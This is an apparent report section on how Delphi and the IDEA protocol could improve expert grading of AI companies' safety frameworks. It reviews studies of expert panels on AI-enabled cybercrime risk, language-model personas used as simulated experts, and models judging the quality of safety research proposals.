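Weights can make an informed grader count for more, but the other graders still won't know what she knows. If she has noticed a loophole in a company's safety framework, they will go on grading as if it weren't there. Delphi and the IDEA protocol are meant to fix this before anyone averages the grades. In both, people judge privately, learn something about each other's judgments, and then judge again.

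### How the two procedures work

Delphi grew out of work by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at RAND in 1953. Dalkey describes three problems with ordinary committees. The person who talks most has the most influence, although talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot. Much of the conversation is about the members' own interests. Members also feel pressure to conform. Delphi has a feature to counter each problem:

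- Panellists answer questionnaires anonymously, so nobody can dominate.
- Organisers run several rounds and send everyone a summary of the previous round's answers, which keeps out irrelevant talk. At RAND the summary was usually the median and the quartiles (the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers), and sometimes included people's reasons.
- The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median of the last round, so nobody has to agree with anyone.

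IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a more recent method based on Delphi. Each person studies the question and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates without names and leads a discussion, where people explain their reasoning, share evidence and clear up different readings of the question. Each person then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these without asking the group for a consensus. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run clinical trials of rare diseases, recommends leaving out the names so that seniority and reputation have less influence.

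Experts using IDEA usually estimate quantities that can be measured later, but *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to score a list of emerging issues, which is closer to grading.

Many IDEA studies use a four-step question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, in per cent, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

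People choose their own confidence level because earlier research found that this makes them less overconfident. But a range that one person holds with 50% confidence can't be compared directly with another person's 90% range, so the organisers rescale every range to the same level, often 80%:

new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 / confidence

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80 / confidence

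Suppose a grader's best guess is a C (2.0), her range runs from D (1.0) to B (3.0), and she is 50% confident in it. Rescaling to 80% confidence widens each side of the range from 1.0 to 1.6, so the new range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. The organisers cut off any rescaled range at the ends of the grading scale. They use these ranges mainly to compare people's views during the discussion, and anyone who thinks her new range misrepresents her view can change it in the second round.

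### One grade, three outcomes

Suppose five people grade a company's safety framework and give it a B, two Cs, a D and an F. Grader 5, who gave the F, has noticed a clause that lets the company drop its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without them. Grader 1, who gave the B, once advised the company and knows that an internal review board can block a release. The plain average of the five grades is 1.6, a D+, but someone who knew both facts would give a D (1.0).

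Here are three ways the second round might go:

| Grader | First grade | After seeing only numbers | After sharing reasons | After deferring to Grader 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (knows the review board) | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 (noticed the clause) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
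| Standard deviation | 1.02 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

In the simplest form of Delphi, the graders learn that the median is a C and that the middle half of the grades runs from D to C. Graders 1 and 5 see that they are far from the rest and move closer. The standard deviation falls by almost half, but nobody has learned about the clause or the review board, and the average moves slightly further from the right grade.

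If the organisers also circulate the graders' reasons anonymously, the other graders can look up the clause and lower their grades. Grader 5 learns about the review board and raises hers a little, and the average is then correct.

An IDEA discussion could achieve the same. Suppose Grader 1's rescaled range runs from 2.2 to 3.8 and Grader 5's from 0 to 0.9. These ranges don't overlap, which suggests that at least one grader knows something the other doesn't. The facilitator would ask both to explain their reasoning.

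But suppose Grader 1 is a famous professor who speaks first and says the company takes safety seriously. Grader 5 mentions the clause late, and the others assume it is a legal formality. They give their second grades privately, but the professor has already influenced them. The average rises to 2.2, which is twice as far from the right grade as the first average was.

The graders agree more in all three cases, so an organiser can't tell from the grades alone whether they have learned anything. It would help to ask everyone to write down why they changed a grade. Three people citing the same clause would suggest that they had learned something, but not if their reason was just "the group's view".

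Some knowledge also spreads more easily than the rest. Anyone can check the clause in a minute, but the others have to take Grader 1's word about the review board, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent him from mentioning it at all. Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) lists this tendency among the main weaknesses of group discussion, along with deference to dogmatic or dominant members.

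### When a second round moves the average

Exchanging numbers can improve a panel's average even if nobody gives reasons, provided that the better-informed members hold firm. Suppose each grader moves some fraction f of the way from her first grade to the average. Then

new average = old average − covariance of f and first grade

If every grader moves the same fraction of the way toward the average, the covariance is zero and the average doesn't change. If Grader 5 doesn't move and the other four go halfway, the average falls from 1.60 to 1.44, closer to the right grade. But the average would shift just as far toward an ignorant grader who was merely stubborn.

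Delphi depends on whether people who are wrong change their answers more than people who are right. Dalkey found some evidence that they do among RAND's students. How much the students changed their answers depended on how far they were from the true answer as well as from the group's median.

Bolger and colleagues tested what changes people's minds. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future, then showed each person answers and reasons that others had given earlier. Whatever the person had answered, twice as many of the others disagreed as agreed. The team varied the size of this simulated group from 7 to 19, counting the participant. People changed their answers less often in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, and then more often as the groups grew to 19. But group size had no effect on whether the changes made them more accurate. People who were surer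 of their first answer were no less likely to change it, which is bad news for the theory that knowledgeable people hold firm. (People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness changed more often.)

Panellists give mixed explanations for changing their scores. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* collected 2,298 reasons that people in Delphi surveys gave for changing a score. The most common, with 482 mentions, was having had time to reflect, which doesn't require a panel. Thinking about other people's points of view was second, with 424 mentions, 291 of which came from seeing other participants' scores.

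Anonymity does not remove all the social pressure. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, point out that a panellist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise, and that panellists are still strongly drawn towards the consensus. A panel as small as the Index's also has little anonymity. If one of five graders is a lawyer, the others can guess who wrote the paragraph on employment law.

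### Is Delphi more accurate?

RAND's own experiments give Delphi modest support. In one experiment, two groups of five graduate students answered 20 general-knowledge questions. Each group answered half of them by discussing them and trying to reach agreement, and the other half through four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on 7, a difference that could be due to chance.

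In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles, and answered again. Their median became more accurate on 8 questions and less accurate on 4. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. This improved the median on 9 questions and worsened it on 8.

Dalkey also describes an experiment by a researcher named Campbell, in which students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi teams were more accurate on 13 of them, and teams that worked however they liked were more accurate on 2. When the teams later met to discuss some of the indices, the discussion made the Delphi teams' forecasts worse in 7 of 9 cases but improved the other teams' forecasts in 6 of 9.

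Dalkey concluded that discussion more often makes estimates worse than better, but that may not apply to grading AI companies. The students RAND tested couldn't look anything up, and few would have had special knowledge of topics such as the number of telephones in Africa. They had little knowledge to share, so the social effects of discussion mattered more. A panel that includes a lawyer and a hacking specialist has more to gain from discussion.

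*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, reviews the later experiments. Delphi was more accurate than a statistical combination of separate judgments in 12 studies, less accurate in 2 and equal in 2. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in 5 studies, less accurate in 1 and equal in 2. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would do better in at least 12 of the 14 untied comparisons with separate judgments less than 1% of the time, and in at least 5 of the 6 with discussion groups about 11% of the time. So the advantage over separate judgments is probably real, at least in the laboratory. But these counts don't show how large it is, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi is better than other structured procedures.

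They also warn that laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea, for example in how expert the panellists are and what feedback they get. They think a Delphi that followed the original specifications might do better.

### Why individual improvement can mislead

Answers usually move closer together in the second round, and this alone makes the individual answers more accurate on average. As the discussion of diverse panels explained, the members' average squared error equals the panel's squared error plus the variance of the grades. In the numbers-only column of the table above, the members' average squared error falls from 1.40 to 0.77 because the variance shrinks, even though the panel's average gets slightly worse.

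RAND's results fit this pattern. Individual scores improved a lot in the second round, and Dalkey attributed much of this to people moving towards the median. But across 287 questions, the groups' own errors shrank only slightly. An organiser who publishes only the average should care about the panel's error, since nobody will use the individual grades.

Agreement can also grow without any gain in accuracy at all, as the recreated NIH panels suggest.

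### First and second estimates in IDEA

Victoria Hemming and colleagues reported a detailed test of IDEA in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. In 2016 they randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. The groups held their discussions by email, and the facilitator collected comments and sent them out each day. Eighteen people dropped out after the first round. One measurement never became available, which left 13 questions to score.

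Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate and 8 became less accurate. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less accurate. If the second round made no difference, at least six groups would improve by chance about 14% of the time.

Averaging helped more than discussion did. In the first round, the typical individual had an error of 0.042 (on a logarithmic scale where lower is better), while the typical group's average had an error of about 0.032. The groups' error fell to 0.027 in the second round, after discussion. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it, without getting wider. This is a real improvement, because groups that had only moved toward agreement would tend to give narrower ranges and miss more often.

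Some of the largest gains came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant had predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the figure to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. An Index grader could also misread a table or confuse two models, and a second round would give her a chance to notice the error.

Participants didn't conform to the group much. They changed their best guesses on only 3 of the 13 questions on average, and about two thirds of those changes were improvements. But when a group's average changed, it improved only about 52% of the time. The study had no control group that simply answered twice, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions.

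### Predicting which findings will replicate

The repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) used IDEA for a task that resembles grading. Participants read a summary of a published social science finding, consulted the paper if they wanted to, and estimated the chance that the finding would *replicate*, meaning that a new study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Like Index graders, they judged quality from documents, but researchers could later check their estimates by running a replication.

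Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, report a pilot in which five groups of five people judged 25 findings whose replication results were already known. Facilitators asked anyone who recognised a result to stay out of the discussion. For each finding, participants had about 15 minutes to read and make an estimate, and about 15 minutes to discuss. The average of all their estimates was on the correct side of 50% for 84% of the findings.

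After discussion, 254 of the 625 individual estimates were closer to the truth, 121 were further away and 250 hadn't changed. Those that improved moved by 13 percentage points on average and those that got worse moved by 11, so estimates came about 3 points closer to the truth on average. Individuals' Brier scores, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 in the first round, fell by 0.03. These gains are in individual estimates, so some of the improvement may come from the estimates converging.

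The pilot also hints at what a useful discussion contains. Participants who gave a wider variety of reasons were more accurate, and the more accurate participants more often mentioned the size of the effect and the reputation of the research field.

Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, found no clear benefit from group discussion. Researchers ran sufficiently large replications of 29 claims from early pandemic papers. Groups of experienced participants were right 69% of the time before discussion and 64% after it, while groups of beginners went from 59% to 66%. These percentages fit 58 verdicts from each kind of group, two per claim, so the experienced groups went from 40 correct verdicts to 37 and the beginners from 34 to 38, and changes this small could easily be luck.

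The averaged answers from a separate survey on the same claims, in which people didn't deliberate, were 72% correct. A simple starting estimate based on the original papers' p-values got 76%. After discussion, the groups got 64% and 66%, which is lower by about 2 to 3.5 claims out of 29. Gaps that small could be luck, but they are no evidence that discussion is better than a plain average.

The largest comparison is in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, in which repliCATS and a rival project judged 3,000 papers. The rival used prediction markets, where people bet on whether a finding will replicate and the price serves as the forecast. On 37 papers with replication results, repliCATS was right 68% of the time and the markets 73%, a difference of about two papers. Both did better than guessing the same answer for every paper, which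 would be right about half the time. The wider programme replicated 49% of the 164 papers it tried to, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

The evidence for discussion is therefore much weaker than the evidence for averaging. Discussion seems to help individuals, and it helped most of the reef groups a little, but it did not clearly help the groups that judged pandemic research. The Index's graders may gain more from discussion because their fields differ more, but no study has tested this on grades of AI companies.

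### A proposal to grade safety frameworks by Delphi

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose seven criteria for grading companies' frameworks from A to F:

- credibility and robustness, or whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it
- feasibility, compliance and empowerment, or whether the company is likely to follow it
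- transparency and external scrutiny, or whether outsiders can check

Each criterion has two to four indicators, 21 in total. Under robustness, for example, graders ask whether the company leaves safety margins, uses several independent safeguards, tests the framework against worst cases and keeps it up to date. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else.

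They suggest three ways to use the rubric and name the costs of each:

| Method | How it works | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade separately, and the organisers average the grades | Experts are scarce, and a rigid questionnaire can miss nuances |
| Delphi | Experts grade, see the group's grades and anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and can then revise | Takes time and coordination, which can lower response rates, and people may follow leading experts instead of the best arguments |
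| Audit | Experts see confidential documents, and may interview staff and watch safety tests | Takes the most time, may cost the most, and depends on the company's cooperation |

The proposal's version of Delphi is closer to IDEA than to RAND's procedure, because consensus is optional and the workshop gives up some anonymity. It therefore has the weakness illustrated by the professor in the example above, which the proposal acknowledges in its warning about leading experts.

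It is unclear whether anyone has run the Delphi version. The AI Safety Index resembles the survey but uses fewer experts and a different list of indicators. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in 2026, but their specialists assessed risks from AI, not companies' frameworks.

### Adding performance weights

Both procedures end by averaging the grades, so the organisers can use a weighted average instead of a plain one. Bolger and colleagues note that Delphi studies usually weight experts equally, but some have weighted them by measured performance. The panel would answer seed questions as well as grade the companies, and the organisers would use those answers to weight the last round of grades.

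The scores should come from people's private first answers. After a discussion, everyone has heard what the best-informed member thinks, so their second answers measure how well the group did rather than how much each person knew. The four-step question also doesn't collect all the information required for the classical model. Experts say how likely the truth is to fall inside a range, but not how likely it is to fall above or below it, and they don't say whether their best guess is a median. Organisers would have to ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% values instead, or use a simpler score, such as how many of a person's ranges contain the truth.

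Weights make less difference once people have shared what they know. If Grader 5 gets a weight of 40% in the invented example and the others get 15% each, the average of the first grades falls from 1.60 to 1.20. After the graders have shared their reasons, the same weights lower the average only from 1.00 to 0.93. If the others defer to the professor, the weights lower it from 2.20 to 1.90, which undoes a quarter of the damage. Weights are therefore most useful when the discussion has failed, if they favour the right person.

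A short quiz may not identify that person. Participants in both replication studies took a 22-question quiz on statistics and research methods. In the pilot, which had only 25 participants, higher scorers tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.34 before discussion and 0.46 after. In the pandemic study, which had about seven times as many participants, quiz scores had almost no relationship with accuracy.

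### What volunteers would have to do in ten days

By the earlier estimate of 232 grades in winter 2025, each grader had to give about 29 in ten days.

A two-round Delphi could just about fit in the time available. Graders might have five days to grade, staff two days to summarise the grades, and graders three days to revise them. Before revising, each grader would have to read more than 100 short justifications from colleagues, which would take about two hours at a minute each. Staff would have to edit all 232 justifications without distorting them or revealing who wrote them. This version of Delphi would also have to require justifications, which are now optional.

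IDEA would take longer. The repliCATS pilot allowed half an hour per judgment. At that rate, 29 grades would take 14.5 hours, half of it in discussions that everyone grading the same domain would have to attend. The pilot's participants set aside two days to judge 25 findings and received money towards their travel. Discussing by email avoids the scheduling problem, but it took five weeks in the reef study. Graders could save time by discussing only the companies they disagree on most, but they would then miss any mistake they all share.

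Experts also drop out of longer procedures. In the reef study 24% dropped out, mostly because they were too busy, and Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group, which is more than the Index's whole panel. If errors are independent, losing one of a domain's four graders raises the typical error of the average by 15%, which would roughly cancel the improvement the reef groups gained from their second round.

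## What happened when structured panels judged AI risk?

SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, has twice used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. Its panels were about as small as the Index's. For one panel, it published each participant's answers before and after discussion, so readers can see who changed their mind.

### A workshop on malware

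In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how AI changes the chance that a criminal group successfully develops and deploys malware against a large company. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. The experts knew only the hardest exercise that a hypothetical AI model could solve from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking exercises. They considered five exercises in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest.

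The organisers invited 20 people from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government, and nine took part. They met online for two hours in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation kept apart. Each exercise took 15 minutes: 7.5 for reading and a first estimate, 5 for discussion and 2.5 for a second estimate. Two people left after the first hour and two others misunderstood the question, so the results for the last three exercises come from five people.

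These are the groups' average estimates of the criminals' chance of success:

| Fastest human time on the hardest exercise the AI can solve | Group A, first | Group A, second | Group B, first | Group B, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
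| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

The 42% comes from one person who first answered 75% and then 30%, apparently because the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding. Most other changes were small. Participants changed 19 of their 29 estimates, but the median change over all 29 was one percentage point.

On the fourth exercise, discussion narrowed the range of answers within each group but widened the gap between the groups. Group A's answers ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two remaining members both settled on 33%. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. The recreated NIH panels showed the same pattern, since members of the same panel agreed with each other but not with other panels.

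The two groups settled on different arguments. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so an AI model that solves hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B replied that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Both groups read the evidence correctly but disagreed about what a benchmark score means outside the benchmark. An Index grader has to decide the same thing when reading a company's test results.

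The split may have started by chance, or the groups may have already influenced their members while discussing the first exercise. On the second exercise, everyone in Group A gave a higher first estimate than everyone in Group B. If seven people with fixed opinions are divided at random into groups of four and three, one group ends up entirely above the other only about 6% of the time (2 in 35). Later "first" estimates were certainly not independent of earlier discussions, because one member of Group B explained an estimate for the last exercise by citing what the group had said.

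Murray and colleagues combined the second estimates with equal weights and fitted a curve through them. They reported a chance of 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that can solve the hardest exercises. The plain average for the last exercise is 58%, but the five answers were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%, none of them close to that average. If two of the five people had come from Group A and three from Group B, the average would have been about 51%. The Index's averages could hide a similar split from readers.

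The participants also found faults in the question. Some were unsure whether the AI could solve an exercise once or every time, and how well the company was defending itself, so they based their estimates on different assumptions. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

### Fifty estimates for one scenario

Estimating how much damage AI might cause takes more than a single probability of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this by dividing an attack into parts. Experts estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the harm a successful attack does. Multiplying these gives the expected harm per year. The experts make each estimate for about five levels of AI ability, again defined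 by the hardest exercise the AI can solve.

The procedure is more thorough than the two-hour workshop. Participants receive advice on forecasting and do short calibration exercises. They work on their estimates alone over a longer period, and superforecasters question their reasons in the discussion. The same people estimate every part of a scenario. One scenario takes up to a month of part-time work.

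Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer was paying attention. They gave him twelve probabilities to check, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting explanation, and he objected to all three. They tested only one person, but an organiser could easily copy the method by planting a few false statements in practice evidence sheets and seeing which graders notice them.

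Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part, and this panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates in all. For each estimate, they had to answer IDEA's four-step question and give reasons, so each expert had to provide 200 numbers per round and 400 over the two rounds. By comparison, an Index grader in winter 2025 gave about 29 letter grades.

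The experts disagreed much more about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about the unlimited quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some of this is because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, while guesses about the number of attackers can differ by any amount.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reanalysed the panel's answers and found that the spread of estimates fell by about a quarter between the rounds. Nobody knows whether the estimates also became more accurate, because there are no true values to compare them with.

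A few answers were odd even after this preparation. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, apparently without noticing that value. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI ability. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less certain and give a wider range, and the experts differed in how much they did this. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but it was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another.

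To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each expert is equally likely to be picked, so all have equal weight. Keeping each expert's answers together matters when they are multiplied. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step an 80% chance of success while another gives each 20%. The first expert's overall chance is 64% and the second's is 4%, which average 34%. Averaging the experts' answers for each step first would give 50% per step, which neither expert believes, and 25% overall.

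In these models, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and more capable AI increased it further. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### A survey that crossed fields

More people will take part if the task is shorter. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take to reduce risk. Uuk and two of his co-authors worked at the Future of Life Institute. About 41% of the experts came from universities, 39% from nonprofits and 8% from industry. They answered once, without seeing or discussing each other's answers, and the paper reports the results as simple percentages.

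The experts specialised in five fields: AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. But in the survey they had to judge how every measure would affect four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. For each risk, they chose one of five levels of agreement that the measure would work, said that it wasn't technically feasible, or answered "I don't know".

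Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information drew the most agreement, at 70–91% depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release drew 70–86%, and outside audits before release drew 62–87%. These percentages count all 76 experts equally, so a discrimination specialist's answer about biological weapons carried as much weight as a biologist's. Pooling answers this way can hide the views of the people who know most about a risk. If 15 of the 76 were weapons specialists and all of them rejected a measure that 80% of the others supported, overall agreement would still be 64%.

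Experts could leave a question to someone better informed only by answering "I don't know". On "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, between 25% and 30% of them chose this answer for each of the four risks. The share hardly varied between risks, so they were probably unsure about the technique itself. The level of agreement also depends on whether organisers count these answers. Half of all respondents agreed that unlearning would reduce the risk from weapons of mass destruction, but the share rises to two thirds when those who answered "I don't know" are left out.

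The Index could offer graders the same option for each indicator. This would take them almost no time, and the institute could publish how often they used it. The option depends on graders knowing the limits of their knowledge, though, and a confident outsider will still answer. Reporting the specialists' answers separately would help, if there are enough specialists. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, with 272 specialists, is better suited to such comparisons than a panel of seven or nine.

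### Can language models enlarge a small panel?

SaferAI could not recruit human experts for all nine scenarios, so it used simulated experts for eight of them. Murray and colleagues told a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity experts, called personas, with different backgrounds. They averaged the answers after one round because a second had made little difference in early trials. They also had one human expert look for implausible figures.

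The ransomware scenario had estimates from both the personas and the nine people. The personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such errors grow when a model multiplies its parts, since halving each of three factors makes the product one eighth as large. In some cases, the people's estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the personas'.

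The personas were also less consistent. They sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help criminals less than a weaker one, although the instructions said the stronger one could do everything the weaker one could. They disagreed with each other less than the people did.

*Scalable Delphi* runs the whole procedure with language models. Five personas receive the same evidence, and each writes an estimate with reasons. A language model acting as facilitator then summarises the estimates and the main arguments without naming anyone, and the personas revise their answers. The panel's result is usually the mean or median of the last round's estimates. Lorenz and Fritz tested two leading models of 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, along with three models that anyone can download.

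In one test with known answers, Lorenz and Fritz hid an AI system's published score on a hacking benchmark and asked the personas to predict it from other systems' scores. On three benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Always guessing the average of the other scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points. When the researchers also hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became almost worthless, so the personas had been using what they knew about the systems.

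These are good predictions, but the test used only one round, so it provides no evidence that the Delphi procedure helped. The personas were also overconfident. Their ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts:

| Human study | Closest agreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
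| Malware workshop | GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Group A on average | Both models gave 51–61% on the third exercise, where the two human groups averaged 39% and 30% |
| Ransomware scenario | Probabilities | Numbers of attackers and attempts, especially for very capable AI |
| Melting ice sheets and sea level | The general pattern of growing uncertainty | The most distant years. For 2300 under strong warming, GPT-5.1's estimate was about half the human experts', and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6 |

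When human experts disagree with each other, a model can more easily match some of them. The two groups in the malware workshop were 16.6 points apart on average, and GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Group A, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B. SaferAI's simulated experts, by contrast, tended to resemble the more cautious human experts. Both results count as agreement with experts, but they support opposite conclusions about the risk.

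The most useful result may be that the personas' answers exposed an unclear question about ransom payments. The personas gave much lower figures than the people did. Their written reasons showed that most of them had multiplied the typical payment by the share of victims who pay, but the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The Future of Life Institute could test its grading instructions in the same way and fix unclear wording before volunteers read them.

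### Why fifty personas are not fifty experts

Personas of the same model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz's results allow a rough estimate of how much they share. On the ransomware questions, different personas of one model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. If the model and the persona each add their own variation, and these average differences are proportional to standard deviations, the choice of model contributes (4.8/2.4)², or 4 times as much variance as the choice of persona. All personas of a model then share four fifths of the variance, so the correlation between any two of them is about 0.8.

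By the earlier formula for the variance of an average, n equally accurate experts whose errors have a correlation of r are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. At r = 0.8, five personas are worth 1.19 independent experts, and fifty are worth 1.24. No number of them can be worth more than 1.25. After the personas had seen the summary of each other's answers, they differed by only 0.5 points, while the models still differed by 4.4. The correlation is then about 0.99, and five personas are worth 1.01 experts.

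The true values may be even lower, because different companies train their models on similar texts and this comparison can't detect mistakes that all models share. More elaborate personas probably won't help much. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security experts in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", the average estimates moved by only 2 to 3 points.

Giving each persona its own vote on a human panel could therefore make the panel's average less accurate. The earlier panel had seven graders, each with a typical error of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3 with the others, and its average had a typical error of 0.51. If the organisers add fifty personas of one model, each as accurate as a human grader and with the same correlation of 0.3 with the humans, the model has 88% of the votes and the typical error of the average rises to 0.66. If they instead count the fifty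 personas together as one additional grader, the error falls slightly, to 0.50.

A single language model would be more valuable if it added knowledge the panel lacks. The 2026 panel apparently had no specialist in biology or cybersecurity, so a model could explain what a virology test measures or list weaknesses in a hacking test for the graders to check. Letting it assign grades could create a conflict of interest, because the Index grades the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini.

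### Can models judge the quality of safety work?

Judging the quality of safety work is a very different skill from predicting a benchmark score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this skill by having models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI model wrote the proposals, based on questions that the researchers' field is working on.

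The human side of the study resembles IDEA. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal. They scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had taken no part in that discussion:

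| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so overall the researchers agreed no more often than chance, and discussion did not change that. Only the preferences that people held with strong confidence after discussion agreed clearly more often. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and confidence, but the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, and the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be luck. Confidence was a better guide here than it was for RAND's students, perhaps because each researcher rated it separately for each set of proposals.

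To keep only the clearest cases, the benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled by one researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them, and the other models' scores were too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Guessing on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so even 60% is only about two standard deviations above chance.

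The models had some biases. Changing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it started from, despite instructions not to. A similar bias in grading companies would favour documents that repeat the wording of the Index's indicators.

Fable 5 agreed with 48% of the labels at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. The other four models in this comparison did not improve consistently with more reasoning.

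A low score shows that a model disagrees with these researchers, who may be wrong about which research will prove useful. A reader of the LessWrong post *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before the discussion. Graders for the Index have more time but much longer documents, and the same test would suit them. The institute could have two halves of the panel discuss the companies separately, then check whether they preferred the same ones.

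### From estimating risks to grading conduct

None of these panels graded a company. SaferAI's experts estimated quantities that have a correct value once the assumptions are fixed, even if nobody can observe it. Experts in the survey judged whether measures would work if companies carried them out well, while an Index grader has to judge whether a particular company did so. TASTE comes closest to grading a company, since its researchers scored written proposals on a scale, but the proposals' author had no reason to hide anything, whereas companies choose what to publish about themselves.

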